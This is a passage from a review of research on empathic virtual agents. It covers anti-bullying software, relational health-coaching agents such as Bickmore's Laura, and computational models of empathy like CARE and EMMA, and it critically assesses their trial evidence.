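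The trial offers indirect evidence on whether pity for the character helped victims. Among victims in the FearNot! classes, those who took part in more advice sessions with the character were more likely to have escaped bullying at one week, with odds about 9% higher for each extra session (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 18%). The number of bullying episodes they watched and the total time they spent on the program made no difference. If pity explained the benefit, watching John suffer more often should probably have helped too. The result fits better with practice as the explanation, and Sapouna and colleagues suggest that children gained confidence from seeing their advice succeed. But the trial did not assign children to give more advice, and those who did may have been better at typing or more determined to solve problems. The relationship also did not hold among the UK victims alone,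 the group for whom the program seemed to work.

*Inter-cultural differences in response to a computer-based anti-bullying intervention* (Watson and colleagues, 2010), a further analysis from the project, found that the program did not raise children's knowledge of how to cope with bullying overall, though German children's scores did improve. Another analysis, by Vannini and colleagues (2011), examined whether FearNot! led children who had been neither bullies nor victims to start defending others, according to their classmates. It did in Germany but not in the UK. The new German defenders had also been better than other uninvolved children at understanding what the virtual victims thought and felt.

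British victims escaped victimisation sooner without an overall gain in coping knowledge, while German children learned more about coping and defended victims more but were not victimised less. These results are hard to reconcile with the program's theory that children escape because they have learned to cope. The two countries may have responded to different parts of FearNot!, or some of the results may be chance findings in subgroups. The German defenders are the project's best evidence that empathy for a character goes along with kinder behaviour towards real children, but children who are good at reading a cartoon victim's feelings might have become defenders anyway.

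A later, larger trial tested KiVa, an anti-bullying program developed in Finland. KiVa trains teachers to give lessons to whole classes over a school year, with a strong emphasis on how bystanders behave. Bowes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 118 UK primary schools, with more than 11,000 pupils in the analysis, to KiVa or to their usual practice. After a year, the share of pupils who reported being bullied had fallen from 20.3% to 17.7% in KiVa schools and from 21.6% to 20.7% in the other schools. The difference between the groups was smaller than the one FearNot! showed at one week, but it comes from a randomised trial and was still present after a year.

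Three half-hour sessions on unreliable software were unlikely to match that. Sapouna and colleagues recommended booster sessions and suggested testing FearNot! as part of a wider curriculum. They had deliberately left out teacher-led lessons so that they could isolate the effect of the software.

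## Relational agents in health care, from 2003

As a doctoral student of Picard's at MIT, Timothy Bickmore built a computer character for people to talk to every day for a month. By comparison, children used FearNot! for less than an hour in total. Bickmore chose exercise advice as the character's subject partly because it gave people a reason to come back daily.

Bickmore also chose it because health researchers could already measure the relationship between a helper and a client, which they call the working alliance. The standard questionnaire has 36 statements in three groups, which cover liking and trust, agreement on goals, and agreement on the tasks for reaching them. Clients who report a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to drink less, take their medicine and stay in treatment. Bickmore hoped that a program could form a stronger alliance with its users by behaving like a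 good human adviser, and that they would then exercise more.

### How Laura worked

The adviser, Laura, was an animated woman on the user's home computer. She spoke in a synthesised voice and gestured, and the user replied by clicking one of a few phrases in a menu. A session took about ten minutes.

The menu was a response to problems with REA, a virtual estate agent that Bickmore had built with Justine Cassell. They found that speech recognition could not cope with small talk. Even when a hidden person interpreted their speech, users felt that REA wasn't really listening, because her fixed stock of lines often didn't fit what they had said. With a menu, the script's author knows everything the user can say at each point and can write a suitable reply to each option.

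In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Bickmore and Picard print part of a session with a user called Chrissy. The agent, Laura, greets her by her first name and asks how she is doing. Chrissy clicks a phrase in a menu saying she isn't feeling so great. Each phrase leads to a different point in the script, and this one leads to Laura saying she is sorry to hear it. The system has four conversation settings (task-oriented, social, empathetic and encouraging), and the scriptwriter picks one for each part of the script. The empathetic setting automatically changes Laura's facial expression, her intonation and how close she appears to stand.

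After some talk about Chrissy's feelings, Laura asks whether she is a student and where, and then turns to exercise. Chrissy plays no sports, but she tap dances and walks to work. The script can save such answers in a database for later sessions, so if a user says that she likes to exercise with a friend, Laura can ask about it another day. At the end, Laura asks when they can talk again.

Users reported their own moods, so Laura's program did not need a theory of emotion like the OCC model. Her replies matched the user's mood as long as the menu contained the right phrase and the user clicked it honestly. The answer determined Laura's words and facial expression but, as far as Bickmore and Picard describe it, not what she was trying to get the user to do, so this is output selection.

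Alliance between therapists and clients levels off after about seven sessions, so Laura's scripts phased in her friendlier behaviour over the first seven of her thirty conversations, on the same schedule for every user. The earlier agent REA adapted to the user instead. Her program continually estimated how close she was to the user and how threatening each possible question would be, and it chose small talk when the next question (about money, say) was too intrusive for the current level of closeness. In a Wizard of Oz study with 31 people, this small talk increased trust among extroverts but had no effect on introverts.

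### The month-long trial

Bickmore and Picard recruited 101 people, mostly from a college population, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone received a pedometer, charts of their progress and educational pages about walking. The control group had no adviser. The second group talked every day to a business-like version of Laura, and the third to the full, relational version. The business-like version left out the empathic replies, small talk, humour and references to earlier sessions. It also addressed users as strangers, appeared farther away on the screen and gestured less.

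The program ran for 30 days. Two weeks after it ended, the researchers checked whether people were still exercising. The table gives the main averages.

| Measure | No adviser | Business-like Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond with Laura, day 7 (scale 1–7) | – | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| Bond with Laura, day 27 | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (scale 1–7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 | – | 2.04 | 2.52 |
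| Chose a sentimental farewell | – | 35% | 69% |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, days 22–30 | 5.32 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| Steps a day, days 22–30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |

People liked the relational version of Laura more and were more willing to keep working with her, and this was still true two weeks after the program ended. In their last session, users could choose between a plain goodbye and one that told Laura they would miss her. About twice as many users of the relational version chose the second. That choice is weaker evidence of attachment than it seems, because people who have spent a month in friendly conversation may just be answering in the same style.

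Of the three parts of the working alliance, only the bond differed significantly, and even this result is doubtful. Bickmore and Picard report a t value of 2.26 for day 27, but an ordinary t-test on their printed averages and standard deviations gives about 1.2, which is not significant. They do not explain the discrepancy. The results for liking, the wish to continue and the farewell are better supported by the same check, although for liking this depends on the researchers' one-tailed tests.

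The evidence on continued use is limited. Twelve people, spread evenly across the groups, dropped out during the month. Users of the relational Laura opened slightly more educational pages per session than users of the non-relational Laura (1.39 against 1.16), but the difference was not significant. They were no more eager to continue using the system as a whole, although three of them pleaded with the experimenters to leave it running.

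People who used the relational version of Laura did not increase their exercise significantly more than the other two groups. All three groups became more active during the month and fell back afterwards. By the follow-up, 63% of those who had completed the study were at or below their starting level, and the drop was sharpest in the relational group. Many participants had already been exercising for half an hour a day at the start, which left little room for improvement. Among the roughly 45 least active participants, those with either version of Laura reached the 30-minute goal on more days in the final week than those with no adviser (5.66 against 3.36). But the researchers defined this subgroup after the study had begun, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of Laura's relational behaviour.

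Bickmore and Picard suggest that a stronger bond may not be enough without more agreement on goals and tasks, or that the sample was too small. Based on the users' comments, repetition is another possible explanation. Although the scripts varied from day to day, most of the people interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point in the month. One was very motivated at first, when every response seemed new, but by the end could predict some of Laura's replies. Later chatbots built on language models largely avoided this problem.

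### Exercise, medication and hospital discharge

Bickmore's group then built agents for people who were older, more ill or less used to computers than MIT students. The largest of its exercise trials, which Bickmore, Silliman and colleagues published in 2013, had 263 older patients. One group had a tablet with a virtual coach for two months, and for the next ten months could talk to the coach only at a kiosk in their clinic's waiting room. The control group had just a pedometer. After two months, the group with the coach was walking about 4,000 steps a day, compared with about 3,500 in the control group. By twelve months the gap was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

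This result is better than Laura's, probably because the participants were much less active to begin with. They walked more with a daily coach, at least while the coach was in their home, but the result does not establish why, because the control group had no daily conversation, empathic or otherwise.

In a pilot study published in 2010, twenty people with schizophrenia had access for a month to a laptop agent that encouraged them to take their antipsychotic medication. They talked to it on about two-thirds of the available days, a respectable rate for a group that often abandons treatment, and reported taking nearly all their doses. Since they reported this to the agent itself and there was no control group, the pilot is better evidence of whether they would use the agent than of whether it helped them.

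The virtual discharge nurse had a more limited job, explaining instructions to patients about to leave hospital. Patients often don't understand these instructions, and Brian Jack's team in Boston had shown in a randomised trial that careful teaching by human nurses, followed by a phone call, reduced later hospital visits. The virtual nurse took over the teaching. It went through a patient's discharge booklet page by page on a bedside screen, checked that the patient had understood it, and noted questions for a human to answer. Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack reported in 2009 that patients liked the virtual nurse, including those who had trouble with medical information, and that more of them preferred to get their discharge instructions from it than from a doctor or nurse.

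Patients liked the virtual nurse partly because it had time for them. In an interview for HealthExec's *The computer will see you now*, Bickmore said that patients don't feel talked down to by an agent and aren't embarrassed to have it repeat an explanation. These advantages come from patience and plain language, so an agent that expressed no sympathy would have them too. The patients' preference doesn't show that the virtual nurse kept anyone out of hospital.

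### Virtual and human advisers in COMPASS

If empathy matters in an adviser, a human should have an advantage over a script. King and colleagues (2020) compared virtual and human advisers in the COMPASS trial, which involved 245 inactive Latino adults aged 50 or over in California. They randomly assigned ten community centres to offer a year of walking advice from either a virtual adviser on a computer or trained volunteers from the community.

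King and colleagues tested whether a virtual adviser was at least nearly as good as human advisers at getting people to walk more. They decided in advance that this meant ruling out a disadvantage of more than 30 minutes of walking a week. People with the virtual adviser increased their walking by about 154 minutes a week, and people with a human adviser by about 132 minutes. Allowing for chance, the virtual adviser could have been up to about 21 minutes a week worse, which was within the limit.

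A program with prewritten expressions of sympathy therefore did about as well as human advisers, who could feel sympathy. Perhaps scripted empathy is good enough for walking advice, or perhaps empathy contributes little to it and both kinds of adviser helped by setting goals and checking on progress. COMPASS can't separate these explanations because it had no virtual adviser without empathic lines. It also had no group without an adviser, so some of the reported increase in walking in both groups may have come from joining a study or from participants overstating how much they walked.

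### Atrial fibrillation

In the 2010s, Bickmore and the cardiologist Jared Magnani adapted the idea to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Patients usually need to take blood thinners for years, and many miss doses. *The Atrial Fibrillation Health Literacy Information Technology System* (Magnani, Schlusser and colleagues, 2017) described a first pilot of a smartphone counsellor. A second pilot, *The Atrial Fibrillation Health Literacy Information Technology Trial*, compared 30 days with the counsellor to usual care. The counsellor used the patient's name, drew on earlier conversations and expressed empathy. Quality of life and self-reported adherence improved more in the group with the counsellor.

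Two larger trials ran from 2020 to 2023. According to *Augmenting Engagement in Decentralized Clinical Trials for Atrial Fibrillation* (2025), both measured adherence from pharmacy claims as well as patients' own reports. The claims measure is the proportion of days covered. A patient who collects enough pills for 300 days of a year scores 300/365, or 0.82. Patients can't exaggerate this figure to please a researcher, but they may not take all the pills they collect. They had the agent on their phones for only four months, but the researchers followed them for twelve, so an agent that helped only during those four months would raise the score little.

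The two trials differ in how far their results can be attributed to the agent. Syfrah's *NCT04075994* (2019), a copy of the first trial's registry entry, lists 243 patients in Pittsburgh. Both groups received a heart monitor, and the control group also had a general health app from WebMD, so a difference between the groups would come from replacing the app with a relational agent. In the second trial, with 270 rural patients, Syfrah's *NCT04076020* (2019) lists the monitor only for those who had the agent, so a benefit might come from patients checking their own heart rhythm every day. Neither trial could isolate the effect of empathy, because neither had a version of the counsellor without it.

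An Australian trial used automated phone calls instead of an animated character. Trivedi (2025) reports that quality of life improved among the patients who received the calls, but the researchers had to end the evaluation early and could not show a significant difference from the control group.

### HIV medication

In *Evidence of Efficacy of the My Personal Health Guide Mobile Phone App*, Dworkin, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested an app with a talking avatar for young African American men who have sex with men and are living with HIV. After a month, the odds of reporting that they took at least 80% of their medication were about four times as high in the app group as in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 12.55).

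The effect is smaller than an odds ratio of four suggests. Among the men who answered, 69 of 76 with the app reached the 80% level (91%), compared with 42 of 55 in the control group (76%). The confidence interval is wide because only 20 men fell short of that level.

Missing data are a bigger worry. Of the 253 men who had installed an app, 122 had no adherence figure at one month. They made up 57% of the control group and 39% of the group with the health guide. If men who were missing doses were also less likely to answer the phone, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Dworkin and colleagues had planned to measure the amount of virus in the blood, but the COVID-19 pandemic made samples too hard to collect, so they relied on self-reports.

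The evidence on whether users liked the agent comes from its development, when men in focus groups found the avatar acceptable. The researchers do not report how often participants opened the app in the first month, but the app group's better response rate may be a sign of engagement.

The control group also received an app with an avatar, which taught food safety, so the presence of an animated face alone can't explain the result. But the health guide also sent reminders to take medication, promoted weekly pill boxes and played recorded messages from peers and health-care providers, none of which the food safety app did for HIV. Reminders are an obvious way to get people to take pills, and they can work without making anyone feel understood.

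### What the empathic lines added

Laura's trial remains the most direct test, because it compared the same adviser with and without relational behaviour. But the version without it lacked empathy, small talk, humour, memory and body language, so if people liked the full version more, any of these could be the reason.

The trial is more informative about exercise. If the whole set of behaviours had no effect, empathy probably had little effect, unless something else in the set cancelled it out. A rough calculation from the printed figures puts the difference for users of the relational Laura between 2,700 fewer and 900 more steps a day in the last week or so of the program. A modest benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least among people who were already fairly active.

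Other experiments changed one behaviour at a time. Bickmore and Picard had asked whether a program should let people describe their feelings freely, though it would only partly understand them, or restrict them to a short list so that its reply would fit. Bickmore and Daniel Schulman compared the two approaches in 2007 and found that accurate replies did more to comfort people than freedom of expression. This supports Laura's use of menus, but they measured only how users felt straight after a conversation.

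In 2009, Bickmore, Schulman and Langxuan Yin had a virtual exercise counsellor tell users stories about a human life, either as her own or as someone else's. People who heard the stories in the first person enjoyed the program more and completed more conversations. They did not rate the counsellor as more dishonest, although the stories were untrue of her. Critics of companion robots have made a more general charge of deception. The first-person stories did affect continued use, but they changed what the counsellor disclosed about herself and did not make her more responsive to users' feelings.

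Bickmore told HealthExec that the more human and empathic an agent is, the more likely patients are "to log in and continue an intervention". The story experiment supports the claim about being more human. The closest evidence for empathy on its own is still the frustration experiment by Klein, Moon and Picard, in which empathic replies kept people playing for longer. But that experiment lasted a single session and did not involve health.

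The evidence that scripted empathy makes people like an agent is fairly good, but the evidence that it makes them take their pills or walk further is weak, because agents that changed behaviour also reminded people, repeated things patiently and explained them in plain words. Isolating the effect of empathy would take a trial of two versions of an agent that had the same reminders, information and number of conversations, and differed only in how they replied when a user reported feeling bad. The trial would have to run for months, because an expression of sympathy may work differently the thirtieth time a user hears it.

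## How virtual agents computed an empathic reply, 2005 to 2020

Users of Bickmore's health agents clicked a phrase describing how they felt, and the agent gave a reply that a scriptwriter had already written. From the mid-2000s, other researchers built agents that estimated a person's emotion from the body, the face, the voice or the course of events, and then computed which emotion to show in return and how strongly.

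An agent that has detected sadness can respond in several ways. *The use of affective and attentive cues in an empathic computer-based companion* (Bee, André and colleagues, 2010) illustrates three kinds of empathy with the example of a friend who has failed an important exam. Parallel empathy means looking as sad as he does. Reactive empathy means responding with a different emotion that suits his, such as pity or encouragement. Deliberate empathy means working out what would make him feel better, for example telling him that you failed exams too and that he will get a second chance. This requires a model of how he sees his situation, because the remark only helps if it changes that view. Bee and colleagues designed their agent, a virtual butler called Alfred, for parallel and reactive empathy, and left replies meant to change the user's emotion for further work. Most other agents of the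 period were also limited to these two kinds.

### Body signals in a job interview

The Empathic Companion, which Helmut Prendinger and Mitsuru Ishizuka built in Tokyo, accompanied users through a simulated job interview. Sensors measured the user's skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and the electrical activity of their muscles. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain clues into probabilities, weighed these signals together with the user's answers to the interviewer. Paiva and colleagues list the three replies that followed:

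| Estimated state of the user | Reply |
|---|---|
| High arousal, unpleasant | expresses empathy |
| High arousal, pleasant | congratulates |
| Low arousal | encourages |

The rule is easy to follow but coarse. Fear, shame and anger at a rude question all count as unpleasant high arousal, so the agent responds to them with the same kind of sympathy. It gives a candidate who has quietly given up the same encouragement as one who is relaxed.

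The drop in stress mentioned in the opening section came from a later analysis of the moments when users heard the interviewer's questions. An earlier analysis had found no significant effect. Analysing an experiment in several ways makes a chance finding more likely, so the result needed to be replicated.

Such an agent also depends on how accurately it recognizes the user's emotions. Alfred detected them from the user's voice, using software for which Bee and colleagues report accuracy figures. The software correctly classified 83% of recordings in which actors performed seven emotions. With four categories, it classified 57% correctly when children talked naturally to a robot dog, and 41% when students recorded themselves and the software had not been trained on their voices. Guessing among four categories would give about 25%. At 57% accuracy, an agent that mirrors the emotion it detects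 would show the wrong one more than 40% of the time.

### MAX at the card table

Empathy can go wrong when an agent misreads a person's emotion, but also when it expresses the same emotion as the person. Opponents of MAX, the virtual human from Bielefeld, sometimes reacted badly when his emotion matched theirs.

MAX played the card game Skip-Bo against a person while sensors like the Empathic Companion's tracked the person's state. The experimenters used the signals to trigger MAX's reactions and to measure how players responded. They compared four versions of MAX. One showed no emotion, and another reacted only to its own moves. The "positive empathic" version also showed emotions that matched the player's, and the "negative empathic" version also showed emotions that clashed with them.

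Published accounts of the outcome differ. Paiva and colleagues report that empathic emotions in this competitive setting aroused and stressed players. Becker, Prendinger and colleagues themselves wrote in the abstract of *Evaluating affective feedback of the 3D agent Max* (2005) that players found the absence of *negative* emotions in MAX stressful and irritating, and that empathic feedback helped them accept him as an equal opponent. Lim and Yalçin, citing a later book by Christian Becker-Asano, report that the emotionless MAX irritated players most, and that players' negative emotions eased when he answered their frustration with a calming gesture.

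The accounts are compatible if the problem was that the opponent was always nice. People expect a rival to be annoyed at losing, and one who is pleased seems either insincere or not really playing. On this reading, players disliked MAX's response because it didn't fit his role, not because he noticed their feelings. Hoffman's definition of empathy requires only that the emotion suit the other's situation, so it leaves out the relationship between the two people. None of the models of the time represented relationships in general either, although some included liking or friendship.

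### CARE, which learned from examples

Scott McQuiggan and James Lester, at North Carolina State University, thought nobody understood empathy well enough to write rules for when an agent should mirror an emotion and when it should react to it. They wanted the program to learn this from examples. In the first version of their CARE system (McQuiggan and Lester, 2006), one person directed characters through a task while another set a companion character's emotions, and the program learned from the second person's choices.

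*Modeling Parallel and Reactive Empathy in Virtual Agents* (McQuiggan, Robison and colleagues, 2008) instead used ratings from the people receiving the empathy. Thirty-five college students played Crystal Island, a game that teaches microbiology and genetics, and had 35 minutes to find out why researchers on an island were falling ill.

Whenever the player approached one of the six characters, the character asked how the player felt. The player picked one of ten emotions, and the character replied in a sentence or two. Parallel characters expressed the same emotion, for instance by saying that they found the problem frustrating too. Reactive characters offered encouragement. The player then rated the reply on a four-point scale from "That does not help me at all" to "Thanks, I feel a lot better!"

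The researchers kept the replies that players had rated highly and trained standard classifiers to predict whether each had been parallel or reactive. One was a decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no questions. In an invented example, the tree might choose reactive empathy if the player is frustrated and has already been to the laboratory twice. The table shows how often the decision tree was right on the 2,505 top-rated examples as the researchers gave it more information.

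| Information available | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner type) | 52% |
| The player's actions and situation in the game | 75% |
| + the emotion the player reported | 87% |
| + heart rate and skin conductance | 95% |
| + age, gender, empathy and goal questionnaires | 98% |

The 98% figure probably overstates what the program had learned about empathy. The examples came from at most 35 people, about 70 each or more. The researchers split the examples into ten parts, trained the classifiers on nine and tested them on the last. Unless they kept each player's examples together, which they don't mention doing, the same person appeared in both training and test data. Age, gender and several questionnaire scores together nearly identify an individual in such a small group, so the tree could have learned which type of reply a particular player had encountered, in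 which case it would do much worse with a new player.

If a player liked a parallel reply, the program treated parallel empathy as right for that situation, but the player never saw the reactive alternative and might have liked it more. Both types were almost equally common among the top-rated replies. Each may suit different moments, as CARE assumes, or players may have had no strong preference and the program learned to reproduce an arbitrary assignment. Testing this would have required comparing the trained model with one that chose at random, using new players.

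About half of the replies got one of the two lower ratings. McQuiggan and colleagues suggest that either type of sympathy may have been the wrong response in those cases, and that a frustrated player might have preferred a hint.

### An e-mail assistant that followed the conversation

Magalie Ochs, Catherine Pelachaud and David Sadek designed a talking head that gave users information about their e-mail and inferred their emotions from the dialogue, without sensors on their bodies. The researchers first analysed conversations between people and such agents to find the conditions under which users became emotional. They then expressed those conditions using the psychologist Klaus Scherer's theory of appraisal, in which a person checks an event against several criteria in turn.

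The program used the appraisal criteria to calculate the type and strength of the user's emotion, and gave the agent an emotion of the same type. Two factors from the OCC model affected the strength of the agent's emotion: how much the agent liked the user and how far the user deserved what had happened. The multiplication in the example of Tom and Lena works in a similar way, except that Ochs's agent could not gloat.

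The evaluation compared the empathic agent with one that showed no emotion and one whose emotions did not fit the user's situation. People viewed the empathic version more positively and the ill-fitting version more negatively. Including the ill-fitting version separated the effect of fitting emotions from that of a lively face, as the blackjack experiment did. The result also suggests that misjudged emotions make people think less of an agent, which makes the error rates of emotion recognisers more worrying. But the researchers did not test whether users noticed the agent's different degrees of empathy, so the influence of liking and deservingness remained theoretical.

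### Rodrigues and colleagues' two routes to an emotion

The Portuguese group behind FearNot! added empathy to FAtiMA, the architecture that had given the character John emotions only about his own situation. The new component inferred another character's emotion in two ways and combined the results.

A character can infer another character's emotion in two ways. It can read the other's expression, listing possible emotions with a likelihood for each and taking the most likely as the default. It can also use self-projection, imagining itself in the other's situation and appraising the event with its own rules. For example, a classmate crying over a returned exam might be sad or relieved. If the character would be distressed by a bad mark, self-projection favours sadness.

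Self-projection saves the programmer from writing a model of every other character, which Elliott's taxi drivers needed. But the character then assumes that others want what it wants, as Harry did with Dick. A character who loves dogs will expect a classmate who is afraid of them to be pleased with a puppy. Using both routes helps because the classmate's expression can correct this mistake, unless the classmate hides the fear.

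In *A Process Model of Empathy for Virtual Agents* (2015), Rodrigues, Mascarenhas and colleagues name four factors that strengthen or weaken the empathic emotion. These are the similarity between the two characters, their affective link (how much one cares for the other), and the empathising character's mood and personality. The resulting emotion triggers an action suited to the situation.

The researchers compared a scene with and without the model. The scene had four characters with different roles and different feelings about each other. Paiva and colleagues report that viewers of the empathic version perceived significantly more empathy and a closer relationship between the empathising character and its target. The 2015 evaluation had 77 participants and found that the model significantly changed how they perceived and described what happened between the characters. The viewers were onlookers,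 so the study doesn't show how people would feel if a character of this kind empathised with them.

### EMMA's modulation formula

Hana Boukricha and Ipke Wachsmuth, in Bielefeld, gave the most explicit account of how to adjust an empathic emotion. Their agent EMMA talks with a person and with another virtual agent, MAX, and the person can compliment or insult either agent. When MAX's emotions change, EMMA empathises with him.

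*Modeling Empathy for a Virtual Human* (Boukricha and Wachsmuth, 2011) represents every emotion as a point on three scales: pleasure, arousal and dominance (how much in control one feels). An earlier study produced a function for each of the 44 movements EMMA's face can make, linking the movement to positions on the scales. EMMA uses these functions to turn her own emotion into an expression, and runs them in reverse to infer MAX's emotion from his face. This is the program's version of mimicry, since she uses her own expressions to interpret his. Inferring emotion from MAX's face is much easier than inferring it from a human face.

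EMMA does not respond to everything. She starts to empathise only if MAX's inferred state changes by more than a set threshold within a short time, or if the state itself is extreme enough. The program then blends his emotion with hers:

E_mod = E_own + (E_emp − E_own) × *m*,

where E_emp is MAX's emotion as EMMA perceives it, E_own is her current emotional state and E_mod is the empathic emotion after modulation. The number *m* is a weighted average of factors such as liking and familiarity, each between 0 and 1:

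*m* = (*p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

If *m* is 1, EMMA fully adopts MAX's emotion, and if *m* is 0, she stays as she is. Suppose EMMA's liking for MAX is 0.8 with a weight of 2, and her familiarity with him is 0.5 with a weight of 1. Then *m* = (1.6 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.7. If an insult makes MAX angry, with a pleasure value of −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and EMMA's mood is neutral, her pleasure value becomes 0 + (−0.8 − 0) × 0.7 = −0.56. She is displeased on his behalf, but less than he is.

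The distance between E_emp and E_mod defines the degree of empathy, with a smaller distance meaning a higher degree. The table shows the same calculation for other moods and values of *m*. All these numbers are invented and, for simplicity, cover only the pleasure scale.

| EMMA's own pleasure | *m* | Her pleasure after modulation | Distance from MAX's −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.56 | 0.24 |
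| +0.6 | 0.7 | −0.38 | 0.42 |
| +0.6 | 0.2 | +0.32 | 1.12 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.80 | 0 |

In the second row, a cheerful EMMA empathises less, as Boukricha and Wachsmuth intended. In the third, she barely cares about MAX and would stay fairly happy while he is angry. To catch such cases, the program lets the blended emotion through only if its type is close enough to the type of MAX's emotion. In Boukricha and Wachsmuth's own example, MAX is annoyed and EMMA is happy, and the program suppresses the resulting blend, surprise, because it is too far from annoyance. When MAX is angry and EMMA is neutral, the blend is annoyance, which passes.

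The last row shows a weakness in the definition, which measures how similar the two agents' emotions are rather than how much one agent responds to the other. EMMA is already in a bad mood, perhaps because someone has insulted her too, and she cares very little about MAX. Her emotion matches his exactly, so her degree of empathy is at its maximum, although he has had no influence on her emotion.

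The modulated emotion sets EMMA's facial expression and tone of voice, and higher arousal makes her blink and breathe faster. She also praises the person for being kind to MAX if his pleasure rises to a positive level, and tells them to be kinder if it rises but stays negative.

Boukricha and Wachsmuth planned to test whether people find EMMA's behaviour more adequate when the modulation is switched on. Paiva and colleagues describe the evaluation that followed in 2013, which compared neutral, medium and maximum empathy. In all three conditions, people recognised EMMA's expression of empathy, its degree and her relationship to MAX. People could therefore interpret the formula's output, but this is little evidence of whether they preferred it or benefited from it.

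### M-Path and the importance of the face

M-Path, a later agent by Özge Nilay Yalçın and Steve DiPaola, held conversations with users in real time. It draws on Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal's perception-action model, in which perceiving someone's emotional state automatically activates the observer's own representation of that state. In this type of architecture, one component detects the user's emotion, another expresses the agent's, and a controller between them chooses the response. The controller can pass the detected emotion straight through, which produces simple mirroring, or reason about the user's circumstances first. Lim and Yalçın argue that the level of empathy depends more on the controller than on the quality of the expression.

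A 2019 study of M-Path found that facial expressions alone were enough for users to perceive affective empathy, and that adding verbal expression did not significantly increase it. This finding applies only to the lower level of empathy. An agent's face can show that it has picked up on someone's sadness, but can hardly show that it knows the cause, such as an exam.

Evidence from other agents on the value of the face is mixed. Christine Lisetti and colleagues (2013) built a virtual counsellor for people who wanted to drink less. It mimicked users' expressions and used decision trees to choose replies based on their faces, head movements and answers. They compared it with a neutral-faced version and with plain text. Lim and Yalçin report a strong preference for the empathic counsellor over both. Paiva and colleagues report a clear preference for an on-screen counsellor over text, but say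 the two counsellors did not always differ clearly. On this more cautious reading, much of the benefit came from having a character at all.

### Which agents did more than select an output

The table shows whether, in each design, another's emotion only determines what the agent displays or changes how it ranks all its actions. This is the test from the opening section.

| Agent | What the other's emotion determines | Result of the test |
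|---|---|---|
| Empathic Companion | which of three kinds of comment it makes | output selection |
| MAX at cards | his facial expression | output selection |
| CARE | whether a short reply mirrors or encourages | output selection |
| Ochs's e-mail agent | the type and strength of its expression | output selection |
| Rodrigues's characters | an emotion that triggers a suitable action | a fixed response, which may go beyond display |
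| EMMA | her face, voice and remarks to the person | output selection |
| M-Path | its face and words | output selection |
| MAX building a tower | how far he helps | partly motivation |

The test is a little harsh on agents that can only talk, but even they could predict how each possible remark would affect the user and choose the one with the best effect. CARE came closest to this. Its ratings recorded whether a reply had made the player feel better, which is a crude measure of W(*a*), the effect of an action on the other's welfare. But the researchers used the ratings only to select good examples, which they then trained the program to imitate. With the same data, they could have trained it to predict the rating of each type of reply and choose the type with the higher prediction. Its choice, though only between two options, would then have depended on the player's welfare.

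A fixed rule produces EMMA's plea for kindness from the change in MAX's pleasure. The plea looks like help because it is meant to change how someone else treats MAX. As Boukricha and Wachsmuth describe the rule, EMMA's liking for MAX doesn't affect it, so EMMA would make the same plea for a stranger.

The tower scenario from the opening section is the exception. MAX infers its partner's emotion by taking the partner's perspective on the situation. The same three-step model that EMMA uses then calculates MAX's degree of empathy, which affects how much MAX helps.

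The scenario is limited as evidence of motivation because it covers only this one kind of help and because the tower is a shared project, so helping the partner also advances MAX's own task. Both terms in the equation V(*a*) = T(*a*) + *w* × W(*a*) favour the same action, so an observer can't tell whether *w* is more than zero. A test could give MAX a separate task of his own and check whether he puts it aside when the partner struggles.

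In *Simulating Empathy for the Virtual Human Max*, Boukricha, Becker and Wachsmuth connected an emotion simulation to a belief-desire-intention system, which keeps separate records of what an agent believes, wants and has decided to do. They used the empathy process to recognise and interpret users' emotions, so it mainly informed MAX's beliefs. A designer could also have made the user's well-being one of MAX's desires, where it would have competed with his other goals in every decision.

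Paiva and colleagues point out a lack of research on helping actions. This gap seems to come partly from how researchers evaluate agents. They can show people a few minutes of conversation and ask how empathic the agent seemed, and an agent can score well with just a sympathetic face. Studying help requires an agent that can do something useful, a person with a real problem, and a measure of whether the problem got smaller.

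### Why theory and data both generalised poorly

Paiva and colleagues also found that most models relied on behaviour designed for a single scenario. They suggest that this may be partly because psychologists have not fully explained empathy. That is probably true, but a complete theory would not have removed the difficulty, because a theory of appraisal is general only in outline. It can explain that people are distressed when an event harms their goals, but it does not specify that losing a queen matters in chess, that interview candidates fear silence, or that sending a message to the wrong person is embarrassing. Someone has to write down such details for every new setting, and this is most of the work. Even the chess-playing robot iCat could take account of how a child was doing in the game only because it could evaluate a chess position.

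EMMA's formula also shows how much programmers have to add to a theory. Psychology supports the idea that liking increases empathy, but not the choice of a weighted average or any particular weights. When people recognise EMMA's empathy, they confirm that the program can display empathy, but many other formulas would also have produced a recognisable display.

Data-driven models avoid those guesses but require others, since the researcher has to decide beforehand what to record. CARE recorded places, characters and tasks on Crystal Island, so a decision tree that relies on the laboratory or the camp nurse can't be used in a hospital or a different game. McQuiggan and colleagues add that the gender and role of their characters may have affected the results, and that their players were a small group of computer science students. More players would have improved the model only for Crystal Island.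 A new setting requires new examples, and Paiva and colleagues note that collecting them can take several experiments and many hours of analysis.

In principle, Ochs's mixed approach transferred somewhat better to new topics, because it described what happens in a dialogue rather than its topic. An assistant that misunderstands a request is annoying whether the request concerns e-mail or train times. But her agent's rules covered only emotions caused by the conversation itself. If a user opened a message containing bad news from home, the program had no rule for why the news was bad.

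## Companion robots for older people and the objection that they deceive, from 2006

An agent has to understand why an e-mail is bad news to comfort someone about it, but a robot pet doesn't, because nobody expects an animal to understand. The best-known example is Paro, a robot baby seal that Takanori Shibata developed in Japan. Care homes use it mostly with people who have dementia. In 2006 the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow argued that robots can comfort lonely people only by deceiving them.

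### What Paro does

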